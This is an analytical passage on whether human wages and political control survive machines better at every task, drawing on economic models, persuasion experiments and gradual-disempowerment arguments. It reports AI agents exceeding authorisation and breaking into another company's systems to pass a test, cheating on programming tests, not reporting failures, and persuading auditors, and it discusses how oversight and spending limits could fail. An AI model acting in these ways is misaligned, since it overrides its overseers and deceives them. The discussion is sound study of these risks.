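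If wages are free to fall, poor mobility makes people poorer without leaving them idle, whereas expensive supervision can leave them with no work even at a wage of zero. A lawyer who never retrains can still do work that needs little training, and the proof applies to the tasks open to her. She produces less in an hour than she would have after training, so L(j) is smaller and employers will hire her only at a lower wage.

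If supervision is cheap enough and the other assumptions hold, premise 2 of the either-or argument is right that people can have paid work. But its reason is wrong, because people wouldn't be better than machines at anything. However, *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which task to produce the most, not what anyone gets paid. In the invented kitchen, with compute at $30 and no need for supervision, people are the cheaper cooks whether they earn $9 an hour or 9 cents. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that comparative advantage doesn't determine the number of jobs either.

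## What would set human wages

A cook can't charge more for her work than a machine would cost to make the same meals. Rearranging Hendrickson's rule gives a limit on her hourly wage w, where c is the price of an hour of machine time, and L(j) and A(j) are what she and the machine produce in an hour of task j:

w < c × L(j) / A(j)

A worker can choose among tasks, so the task where L(j)/A(j) is largest sets her wage ceiling. This is the highest wage at which hiring a person costs no more than having a machine do the same work. In the hypothetical kitchen, with compute at $30, the ceiling was $10 an hour.

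Suppose a machine is five times as productive as a person at the task that suits her best. If an hour of machine work costs $100, her wage can be at most $20 an hour, and if it costs $1, at most 20 cents. Two people can agree about everything machines will be able to do and still disagree about whether human workers could earn a living, if they expect different prices for machine work.

A person may also earn less than the ceiling. Smith's human doctor has a ceiling of $400 an hour, a fifth of the $2,000 that compute costs, but she can't charge more than the $200 her hour is worth to the patient. And if enough people take up one task to supply all of it, competition among them can push the wage below the price of having machines do it.

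### The price of machine work

Smith expects machine work to stay expensive however many machines there are. A reader of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* suggested that AI would become so abundant that comparative advantage would stop mattering. Smith replied that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more of whatever AI does best, so anyone who uses AI for something else gives up more. He writes that if output per person reached $10 million a year, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

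However, the price of machine time depends on the least valuable use that someone still pays for, which may be worth far less than the best one. People would give almost anything for the water that keeps them alive, but tap water is cheap because there is enough left over to wash cars. In the invented economy below, machines have four uses, each limited to a million hours a year. People are a fifth as productive as machines at their best task.

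| Machine-hours supplied | Least valuable use served | Highest price at which all the hours sell | Wage ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Engineering | $2,000 | $400 |
| 2 million | Medicine | $1,000 | $200 |
| 3 million | Bookkeeping | $100 | $20 |
| 4 million | Sorting old photographs | $1 | 20 cents |

If companies can supply another machine-hour for $1, including a normal profit, rivals can profitably undercut any company that charges $100. Rivals keep building machines until there are 4 million machine-hours and the price is $1. An hour of engineering is still worth $2,000 to the customer, but she no longer has to pay that much for it.

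Smith's growing demand would add new uses to the table, some of them very valuable. These would raise the price until the builders caught up, which could take years. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, similarly expect that compute may earn very high returns at first, but after a possibly long adjustment may earn only what other capital earns. For the price to stay high permanently, something must stop companies from building more machines.

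Smith made this condition more prominent when he republished the essay in 2026, two years after it first appeared. He complained that most readers thought he was promising good jobs for everyone. He now presents the essay as an argument for legal limits on data centres, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. His critics can accept this version and still expect very low wages without such limits.

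There might also be a natural limit on compute. Smith cites Rock's law, according to which the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But a factory that costs twice as much can still make cheaper compute if it produces more than twice as much of it. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, cite evidence that the quality-adjusted price of microprocessors fell by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004, 29% from 2004 to 2008 and 8% from 2008 to 2013. The decline slowed sharply but continued, and the specialised chips that AI uses kept improving for longer.

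Better algorithms also lower the price of machine work, because they do more with each unit of compute. According to the same paper, algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, and more efficient hardware contributed a further factor of 45. Together, these would cut the cost of training a model to a given level of performance about a million-fold. Thompson and colleagues doubt that either trend can continue indefinitely, since chip makers are approaching atomic scale and algorithms have theoretical limits.

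Machine work may also stay expensive where it has to be almost free of errors. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, estimate that going from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than getting to good. They studied tasks that computer vision could help with, and found that automation would save individual firms money on only about 11% of the work, measured by pay. The share rises sharply when one system serves the whole economy, because many customers split the cost of developing it. These costs are a reason to expect high wage ceilings for a while, but they are a weaker reason once a developer has built a machine that is better at everything.

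### Horses, land and energy

Twenty cents an hour would buy more than it does today, because cheap machine work also makes goods cheap. Suppose baking is the person's best task, and she bakes 20 loaves an hour while a machine bakes 100. If a machine-hour costs $1 and baking needs nothing else, a loaf costs one cent. Her 20 cents buys 20 loaves, as many as she could have baked herself. She gains more by buying goods for which the machine's advantage over her is larger. If a machine makes 1,000 nails an hour and she could make 50, her hour's pay buys 200.

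But baking also needs grain, land and heat. When machines and people need the same scarce resource, the owners of machines may outbid people for it. Smith explains what happened to horses this way. They had a comparative advantage in pulling things, and their feed was getting cheaper, but they also needed stables on urban land and people's time to look after them. Once motor vehicles appeared, that land and time were worth more in other uses.

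He thinks energy could play this part for people. Suppose electricity is a machine's only cost. Let p be the price of a unit of energy, m the energy a machine uses in an hour, a the machine's lead at the person's best task, and s the energy it takes to feed and house her for each hour she works. Her wage ceiling is pm/a and her cost of living is ps, so she can live on her wage only if

m/a ≥ s

The price of energy cancels out. The worker's wage can cover her living costs only if a machine needs at least as much energy to do an hour of her work as she needs to live for each hour she works. If the machine needs less, a higher energy price can't help her, because her living costs rise as fast as her wage ceiling. In the next table, a machine uses 2 kilowatt-hours an hour and is five times as productive as she is, while she needs 10 kilowatt-hours for each hour of work.

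| Situation | Price of a machine-hour | Wage ceiling | Cost of living per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity costs 10 cents | $0.20 | $0.04 | $1 |
| Electricity costs $1 | $2 | $0.40 | $10 |
| Electricity costs 10 cents and a cap on data centres makes machines scarce | $100 | $20 | $1 |

The cap helps because it raises the price of machine time but not of food and heating. Smith's result therefore depends on limits specific to AI. A general energy shortage would make things worse, because it would raise food and heating prices too.

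Smith gives two examples of markets that took resources from local people. Agribusiness uses most of the water in the Colorado River, which has sometimes left households short, and historians think that growing cash crops worsened a famine that killed millions of people in India in the late 1800s. He expects most governments to step in before AI does anything similar, but that is a political judgement and doesn't follow from the economics.

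### High wages with a vanishing share

People can be well paid and still receive almost none of the economy's income. The clearest demonstration is a model by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, supposes that people and compute can both do every kind of work. The amount X of some kind of work that gets done is

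X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the compute that people assign to this work and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. If α is 3, it takes three units of compute to do what one worker does.

His two main assumptions are that every α eventually becomes finite, so machines can do all work if they have enough compute, and that the total supply of compute keeps growing without limit. He also distinguishes bottleneck tasks, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as arts and crafts, which can stay the same size while the rest of the economy grows.

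In the long run, machines do at least part of every bottleneck task. If only people did one of them, its output would stay fixed while everything else grew, and it would become so valuable that somebody would move compute into it. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this. Machines are like a very large country trading with a small one. As Restrepo points out, the large country in that situation can end up producing both goods and setting their relative prices.

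A worker's hour is then worth the compute it saves, which is α for a given task. Her wage approaches the price of compute multiplied by the largest α among the tasks she can do. Since α equals L(j)/A(j), this is the wage ceiling. People who do supplementary work earn less than their ceiling, because at a higher wage machines would take over that work too.

Suppose there are 100 workers, two units of compute could replace each worker, and each unit produces $10 worth of goods an hour.

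| Units of compute | Total output per hour | Hourly wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $4,000 | $20 | 50% |
| 1,800 | $20,000 | $20 | 10% |
| 19,800 | $200,000 | $20 | 1% |

In this table, the labour share falls even though no worker's wage does, because compute grows and the number of workers doesn't. To show how far this could go, Restrepo compares the 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second of a human brain with the 10⁵⁴ that, by one estimate, the economy's compute could eventually reach. All the world's brains together would be a negligible fraction of that.

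But the brain figures are a poor guide to wages, because a machine may need much less computation than a brain for the same result. Korinek and Suh point out that a computer can do a sum in a single operation, while a brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. If engineers find similarly efficient ways to do everything else, α will be small and wages will be low.

Restrepo does prove that total wages would be at least as high as they were before AI. His proof is a general version of the bread example. Suppose a group of workers moved to a zone without AI, produced things in the old way, and earned the old wages. If they earned more there than outside, moving would raise total output, and in an efficient market they would already have moved. So total wages outside must be at least as high as the old wages.

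The proof fails if the zone needs land or energy that the machine economy would also use. It also covers only total wages, so some people could lose a great deal. And it compares the final state with an economy that has no compute, whereas today's workers already use computers. In their reply to Restrepo, Thompson and colleagues therefore think it is much less certain that workers would gain by going from today's partial automation to full automation.

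### Why wages might rise first and then fall

Korinek and Suh's model shows how both comparisons can be right. They rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines become able to do steadily more complex tasks. In the model, output requires every task, and doing more of one makes up poorly for doing less of another. Once a machine can do a task, one unit of capital does as much of it as one worker.

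In one example, there are ten units of capital for every unit of labour. As machines take over more tasks, the owners of capital spread it more thinly across them, while workers crowd into the tasks that are left.

| Share of tasks automated | Capital per automated task | Labour per remaining task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 2 |
| 80% | 12.5 | 5 |
| 91% | 11 | 11 |

As machines take over tasks, wages rise at first because the economy is more productive and the remaining human tasks are scarce. In this example, wages keep rising until machines do about 80% of the tasks, and then fall by about 85%. Even before full automation, when machines do 91% of the tasks, labour is no scarcer than capital, and a worker earns the same as the unit of capital that could replace her.

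In the model, a worker earns this same amount when there is no automation. As automation increases, wages rise from that level and then fall back to it. If wages are now near their peak, full automation could leave people paid much less than they are today, though no less than in a world without machines. Smith draws a milder lesson from the paper, that people would lose the large premium they now get for their skills but would never become worthless.

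The outcome also depends on how quickly people save and invest, because more capital makes the remaining human tasks scarcer again. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases.

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A steady fraction of the remaining tasks each year, but never all of them | They rise forever |
| Baseline AGI | Everything after 20 years | They collapse near full automation |
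| Aggressive AGI | Everything after 5 years | They collapse much sooner |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks very soon, but never all of them | They collapse, then recover as capital accumulates |

The 5 and 20 years in these scenarios come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, and the scenarios are not forecasts. According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises them, wages may fall if automation goes too fast, even if machines never take over every task. When Korinek and Suh add a resource that nobody can produce more of, such as minerals, growth eventually stops and wages collapse, much as in the energy example.

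Restrepo finds that the speed of the change depends on whether compute or algorithms limit it. If compute is scarce, employers automate gradually, total wages rise throughout, and workers have time to move out of each task as machines enter it. If compute is plentiful but better algorithms are still needed, a breakthrough can automate a task at once. When a worker loses her last task of that kind, her wage drops suddenly to the ceiling.

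### If some essential tasks stay human

The labour share doesn't have to vanish if machines can never take over some task that the economy needs more and more of. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adds such tasks to Restrepo's model. Bara, who works at a business school in Barcelona, divides work into cognitive work C and physical work P, and lets output be proportional to

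C^(1−β) × P^β

With this formula, a fixed fraction β of all income goes to whoever does the physical work. If β is 0.5 and only people can do that work, they receive half of all income however much compute there is. Their wages rise with output, and no wage ceiling applies, because no machine can do the work.

Bara changes Restrepo's model by assuming either that no amount of compute can automate some essential physical tasks or that the supply of compute stops growing. Bara describes this as dropping Restrepo's assumption that all tasks take the same amount of compute to automate, but Restrepo already lets the amounts differ. A very large but finite requirement only delays Restrepo's result. In Bara's numerical example, physical work takes ten million times as much compute as cognitive work. The labour share settles at about a half after 11.5 years, but machines can do the physical work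 after about 92 years, and the share is zero by year 100.

These dates mean little because the example has only about half a million full-time workers and treats a figure for the world's computing capacity per second as if it were the total for a year. The assumption that an essential physical task could have an infinite cost matters more. Moravec's paradox suggests that physical work is hard for machines, but they can already do some of it, so a high but falling cost seems more likely. A limit on compute is easier to believe. Thompson and colleagues think that expensive chips could halt growth in compute before automation becomes worthwhile, and cite a study of computer vision in which people remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halves every year.

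In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti study how much such tasks slow the whole economy. They call these tasks weak links, because total output can't exceed what the scarcest task allows. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do extremely fast, though people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

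Jones and Tonetti use the same rule for assigning tasks as Hendrickson, and estimate how its terms have changed in the United States. On individual tasks, the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people. If this continued and machines cost the same to rent, the wage ceiling for a given task would halve about every 23 years. American wages have risen anyway, because people have moved to tasks that machines couldn't yet do well, and faster machines have made those tasks more valuable.

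The two economists then simulate two scenarios. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, which is a sign that the model has broken down and not a forecast. In both scenarios, growth speeds up only slowly while weak links remain.

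The authors call these numbers preliminary. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year, a method they describe as a "heroic measurement". Readers have also interpreted the results quite differently. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, written less than three weeks before the paper's 29 March version, Coey (2026) took the paper to mean that an explosion in growth might be detectable only after 2100.

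Weak links support high wages as long as they need people, because the scarcest task pays the most. Once machines can do the last weak link more cheaply than people, that scarcity is gone and Restrepo's formula applies. Weak links are therefore a good reason to expect high wages to last longer than AI companies predict, but that reason disappears once machines are better at everything.

### How much work human performers could get

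Some work, such as professional sport, would stay human even then, because customers want a person to do it. If no amount of compute can replace a sprinter, her α is infinite and she has no wage ceiling. Bara's formula then also applies with human performance in place of physical work. As long as people spend a fixed fraction of their incomes on human performance, workers keep that fraction of all income.

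In a rich economy, wages could be good even if customers spent only a small fraction of all income on work that must be done by humans. Labour now receives about 60% of income. Suppose the number of workers stays the same, customers spend a fraction h of all income on such work, and the workers receive all of that spending. Average pay would match today's once the economy reached 0.6/h times its present size.

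| Share of income spent on human work | How large the economy must be for average pay to match today's |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6 times its present size |
| 5% | 12 times |
| 1% | 60 times |

Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for people even though machines could do it, such as the work of priests and judges. They find that enough of these jobs can keep wages growing when full automation is technically possible. By their formula, labour stays scarcer than capital if the reserved share of tasks is larger than L/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. The share must be above 9% with ten units of capital per worker, and above 1% with 99 units. This assumes that customers can't easily make do with more machine-made goods and less human work.

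Restrepo asks whether a patient would insist on a human therapist if she could have a system that was as skilled as the world's best therapists, knew her perfectly and never got tired. He suspects that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch, though he thinks hospitality and live performance may stay human because automating them isn't worth the compute. Even then, these workers' wages would have a ceiling unless customers would refuse a machine at any price.

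None of these models measures how many such customers there are. As the closest evidence, Thompson and colleagues cite the fact that people spend more on healthcare, entertainment and education as they get richer. But a family that pays for a nurse today may just want good care, which no machine can yet give. To measure the preference for people, researchers would have to offer customers a human service and an equally good machine service at different prices, and count how many paid extra for the human one. Some audiences do prefer to watch people play chess, but the game employs very few people.

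Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect pay for any work that employers can measure to fall towards the cost of compute. They think people will still find work where value depends on status and human connection, or where someone must check what AI has done and accept liability for it. Checking is a less secure source of work than the others, because a machine that is better at every task is also better at finding mistakes. The authors reply that AI systems checking each other may miss the same mistakes. Accepting liability may require a person however capable machines become, but one person or company can accept it for a great deal of machine work.

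The number of jobs also depends on how many customers each worker serves. A singer can perform for millions of people at once, so even a large audience for human music may create few jobs. Personal attention requires more workers. If every adult wanted an hour a day with a carer, teacher or companion who worked 35 hours a week, each worker could serve five people, and a fifth of all adults would have such jobs. If customers were willing to share that hour in groups of 20, the same demand would employ one adult in a hundred.

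## Whether people could control a system better at everything

Even if machines were better at every task, carers, singers and others whom customers want for their own sake might earn a good living and still have no say in how the world was run. The either-or argument's third premise, about strategy, persuasion and politics, concerns this danger.

In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, Grace (2026) agrees that machines would be better than people at all three, but objects to treating jobs and control as separate problems.

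### Losing influence in ordinary ways

She argues from three premises: people will build AI that does everything better than they do, turn it into agents that act independently, and fail to give those agents the right goals. She concludes that people will then be less able to get resources and influence and to use them for their own goals.

People could lose control to an AI that deliberately killed everyone, which Grace calls a "pretty wild corner case". But people usually gain influence by using their skills to earn salaries, invest, form alliances, persuade others and take political action. Agents that were better at all of these could outcompete people without any dramatic event. Grace expects that if people lost only their jobs, the upheaval would be terrible but probably wouldn't lead to extinction. However, she finds it implausible that people could be unemployable and still do well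 at political strategy.

She accepts that machines could take every job and leave people safe if they cared about people in the right way, and that an extremely competent system could kill everyone while people still had jobs.

In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) also places job loss and extinction on one spectrum, but at different points. Carlini, a security researcher who was moving from Google to Anthropic, thought mass unemployment would require models "quite a bit better" than those of March 2025, and extinction would require models that dominate people at basically every task. Karnofsky expects the dangerous systems to come first. If either is right, one problem could arrive years before the other, and governments would need to prepare for them separately.

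AI agents might also gain influence slowly through ordinary competition. Suppose they manage 1% of the world's investments and earn 8% a year, while people manage the rest and earn 4%. If everyone reinvests all their returns, the agents will manage half of the total after about 122 years. This would happen much sooner if savers moved their money to the agents' funds, as many would after a few good years. But the savers would still own the money and the profits under current law, which doesn't recognise software as an owner. To gain influence by investing, the agents would have to direct the money towards goals that the savers didn't share.

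### Where an agent's goals would come from

Being good at a task doesn't give a system any goal beyond that task. A chess engine that beats every grandmaster does nothing to stop its owner from switching it off, even during a game it is winning. So machines could become better than people at everything without having goals of their own.

The economist David Friedman says one reason he doubts the most pessimistic forecasts is that he doesn't understand how human beings come to have purposes. He therefore can't tell whether advanced software would have purposes of its own or would only be a very advanced tool.

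To compete with people, though, an agent may not need purposes in the human sense. It only has to keep choosing actions that lead to some result, and find another way when something blocks it. Developers already build such systems by training models to score highly, connecting them to tools and giving them tasks. The agent that books a weekend in Lisbon has a goal of this kind. Money, passwords and more running time help with almost any task, so an agent that plans well may also make getting them a goal, even if nobody has told it to.

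The premise that people will build independent agents is the safest of the three, because companies already sell them. Carlini expects companies to use AI systems in place of employees even where the employees would do the job better, because the systems work at any hour, don't ask for raises and don't object to immoral orders. He adds that people usually say when a job is too hard for them, whereas the AI systems he knew would attempt it anyway and not report that they had failed. Managers could therefore hand over important decisions long before machines were good at making them.

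It is much less certain that the agents will have the wrong goals. GPT-5.6 Sol's frequent cheating in METR's tests is some evidence that they might, but cheating on programming tests is very different from working against people in general. Grace's conclusion depends entirely on the agents having the wrong goals, but her post states this premise without defending it.

Agents might also do exactly what their owners want, which most people could still find alarming if the owners were few.

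### Directing someone more capable

Even if an agent's goals were slightly wrong, people might be able to supervise it. They often direct others who are more capable than they are.

A patient who knows no medicine can hire a surgeon. She knows she wants to walk without pain, and she can tell afterwards whether the operation worked. She can ask a second surgeon whether it is necessary. If the first surgeon is careless, she can hire a lawyer, who knows more about lawsuits than the surgeon does. The surgeon also has a reason to be careful, because he could lose his income and his licence.

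A machine that was better at everything would remove most of these protections. The best second opinion would come from another machine, perhaps a copy of the same model with the same faults. The system would be better at litigation than any human lawyer opposing it. The threat of losing an income or a licence deters only people who want to keep them, so it might not deter a machine.

A patient could still judge the result of a treatment, but this protects people much less in work such as diplomacy or long-term investment, where results are slow to appear or hard to judge.

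A company's directors usually know less about the business than its chief executive, but they can dismiss him. The dismissal takes effect because the bank stops accepting his signature, the staff stop following his instructions and the guard at the door turns him away. Directors could withdraw a machine's authority in the same way, as long as whoever carried out the decision obeyed them and not the machine. They might not be able to if the same system ran the payments, managed the staff and controlled the door. They would also need a replacement. A deputy can take over from a chief executive, but if no person could run the company nearly as well as the machine, dismissing it might mean losing to competitors who had kept theirs.

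Directors also have limited time. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to take over most of the decisions Tim Cook made at Apple, though the writer worries this may be a misreading. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day, ten of them bad, and the directors review 20 at random. They have a 2% chance of seeing a bad decision on any given day and about a 45% chance over 30 days. They will probably discover a recurring fault within a few months, if they can recognise it. But if a single decision does all the harm, they have only a 1 in 500 chance of reviewing it.

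The directors would do better to make the system wait for their approval before doing anything large or irreversible. They would then depend on the system's own explanation of why they should approve, so it would matter how persuasive the system was.

### From paid work to power

People are already paid to do much of the work of gaining power. Companies hire lobbyists and negotiators, parties hire campaign managers, and governments hire spies and generals. A machine that was better at all paid work would be better at these jobs too. If it were better at only most paid work, these jobs might be among the exceptions, so we need evidence about particular skills.

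There is now good evidence about one of them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI systems and people tried to persuade 6,923 participants in 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how much further each group of persuaders moved opinion than those chats did.

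| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Of the participants who at first opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

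The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that could show them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 after it. Their own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

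In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

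The paper *Artificial Influence* (2023) predicted that AI persuaders would benefit from never getting tired and from choosing the best of many drafts. A 14-minute chat is too short to test stamina, so AI might have a larger advantage in a months-long campaign.

These results are awkward for Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor. They predicted, in a passage they quote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at persuading people to act against their own interests. The experiments don't quite test this, because someone who agrees with a policy gives nothing up, and someone who gives 20 pence to a children's charity may be glad she did. But Narayanan also argues, in the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, that most tasks are unlike chess, where people are limited by how fast they can compute. Persuasion by text was like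 chess in this respect, since the AI no longer did better than people without its speed.

Persuading someone in a chat is very different from winning power. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The participants had also agreed to take part and were talking to strangers. The human persuaders didn't include experienced politicians or negotiators, and nobody met face to face. The experiments didn't measure the skill a politician needs to keep her voters for twenty years.

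The results are more worrying for supervision, because to get one action approved, a system would have to persuade only the few people whose job was to read what it wrote, and the effect would have to last only until they approved. The participants were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with the wrong objectives could influence the people who audit them.

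### Capability and power

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor divide intelligence into capability and power, and define power as the ability to modify one's environment. For example, a persuasive system has no influence if it can't reach anyone. They claim this distinction rebuts the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour superfluous (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control and to spend a growing share of their working time controlling AI.

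Power depends on access, resources and permission as well as skill. A hospital's AI purchasing agent might negotiate better than any human buyer, but it couldn't buy an ambulance if the payment system blocked every order above $500.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many limits like this lie outside the AI, so it couldn't overcome them by improving its own design. Velikov's summary of *AI as Normal Technology* lists several of the essay's controls, including audits, fail-safes and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access it needs for its task. These controls don't require alignment, which means giving a system the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor write in the guide that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

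That may be true of a system that is better than people at some things, but it is hard to believe of one that is better at everything. The $500 limit is software, and such a system would be better than any human engineer at finding flaws in it. The hospital could require a signature on paper instead, but the agent could then try to persuade whoever signs.

People may also remove the limits themselves. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish says the disagreement is about whether greater capability inevitably brings greater power. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions and rules can prevent that. The post gives the reply that the profit motive and the race between the United States and China will overcome such obstacles. In the hospital's case, medicines might sell out within minutes during a shortage. If a neighbouring hospital's agent can spend $50,000 without approval, the first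 hospital's patients will go without until the hospital raises its own agent's limit. Each increase could be sensible, but after enough of them the agent would control most of the budget.

Some developers plan to give AI systems broad access from the start. Dario Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology* includes both intelligence exceeding a Nobel Prize winner's in most relevant fields and every interface that a person working remotely would have, such as a keyboard, a mouse and an internet connection. Amodei heads Anthropic, which might sell such a system.

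Competition doesn't always override safety limits. Airlines compete fiercely, but regulators still require two pilots in the cockpit of a large passenger jet. Even *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, accepts that new technology spreads slowly where safety is critical. A hospital that lost a million dollars on one bad order would soon lower the system's spending limit again. People are less likely to correct a mistake when somebody else bears the loss, and they can't correct one that is irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability doesn't automatically bring power, but this protects people only while they keep refusing to give systems access that would make them money.

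### What superiority at everything would add

According to OpenAI (2026), AI agents it was testing in July 2026 exceeded their authorisation and broke into another company's systems. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents were looking for answers that would help them pass the test. Those agents were not better than people at everything, so people can lose control of AI systems while still being better than them at many tasks. The first case of the either-or argument is therefore less safe than it sounds.

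Such failures would be harder to find and fix if machines were better than people at every task. When agents misbehave today, people can call in investigators who are still better than the agents at some of the relevant work, or they can switch the agents off and do the work themselves. If machines were better at everything, the best investigators and the best designers of new controls would be machines. People could use some machines to check others, which might work if the machines had different faults and couldn't cooperate, but people would have to rely on machines to find out whether those conditions held.

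The size of the lead would matter too. By the definition used here, a machine can be better than people at everything by a tiny margin, and a lawyer who is slightly better than her opponent still loses many cases. The definition also compares people and machines under the same conditions, but in a struggle for control, people would start with nearly all the land, weapons and power stations. Even a chess engine that beats every grandmaster can lose to a strong amateur if it starts without its queen. A machine that was only a little better at strategy might never overcome people's initial advantage, though it would have a much better chance if they had already put it in charge of the land, weapons and power stations.

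## Who would hold power when human labour is not needed

Even if engineers could make every AI system do exactly what its owner wanted, most people would still own very little of the machinery that ran the world. Until now, people who own almost nothing have had some power over people who own a great deal, because owners and governments needed them to work, pay taxes, fight and carry out orders, and they could refuse.

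### What people can refuse to do

In a hypothetical port, each docker does work worth $100 an hour to the company and is paid $30. If the dockers strike, the company loses $70 an hour for each of them. It loses much less if machines can take over at once.

| Cost of having machines do an hour of a docker's work | What the company loses for each docker-hour of a strike |
|---|---|
| Machines can't do it | $70 |
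| $35 | $5 |
| $30.50 | 50 cents |
| $20 | Nothing, because it saves $10 |

In the third row, the dockers still have jobs because they are slightly cheaper than machines, but a strike would hardly hurt the company. Anyone whose pay is close to the wage ceiling is in this position. Comparative advantage could therefore keep people in work long after they have lost their bargaining power.

The same can happen to a whole economy. In the example based on Restrepo's model, 100 workers earned $20 an hour however much compute there was. If they all stopped work, output would fall by half with 200 units of compute, but by only 1% with 19,800. A general strike today would do far more damage than either, because machines can't yet run hospitals or power stations without people.

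*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines what would happen to the other kinds of leverage. A government that taxes wages collects more when its people are healthy, educated and willing to work, and it relies on most of them to pay without being forced. If AI companies earned most of the income, the government could fund itself by taxing them, and spending on schools would no longer bring in enough tax to cover its cost. A government could come to rely on AI for much of its revenue while AI was still a small part of the economy. Around 1900, nitrate and iodine made up about 14% of Chile's economy but supplied half of the government's revenue.

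*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but catastrophic case in which a few AI companies supply much of the world's mental work. The leverage that taxpayers lost would pass to these companies, because they could withdraw a service that a country can't manage without, as dockers can at a port.

Ordinary people have also had leverage because states needed them as soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they depended on their citizens. A state that needed motivated soldiers and capable workers had reasons to extend schooling and political rights. A state with an army of machines could fight a war that most of its people opposed.

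Finally, a government needs people to carry out every order it gives, and those people can refuse. Police officers and soldiers have relatives among the protesters, and if a ruler harms his troops' families, the troops may let someone else overthrow him. Officials and judges also have some discretion in how they apply the law. Machines doing these jobs would have no such family ties. They could also watch far more people than any secret police could, and might predict a protest early enough to prevent it.

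People would probably lose this leverage gradually. Robots still do physical work badly, so a government might need human police for years after it stopped needing human clerks.

### Economy, culture and state

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep society serving their interests. One is explicit, such as voting or choosing what to buy. The other is implicit, and exists because no economy, culture or state has ever been able to function without people. They suspect that the implicit kind has more effect, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

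Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and most people can spend only because they earn. If wages dwindled, companies would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. In culture, people have always been the ones who spread ideas, so an idea that ruined the communities that believed it tended to disappear with them. If machines wrote and recommended most of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading after those communities were gone.

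People usually hope that one of these systems will correct another, as when a government regulates a market. But their influence on each other can also do harm, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape public policy and attitudes. A company that grew rich by replacing its staff with machines could lobby against limits on doing so, and the weaker laws would make it even richer.

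Even a government that resisted by taxing AI companies and supporting everyone with the money might make people more dependent. It would gain economic power over its citizens as they lost their economic power over the government. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because people's welfare would depend entirely on the state's continued goodwill.

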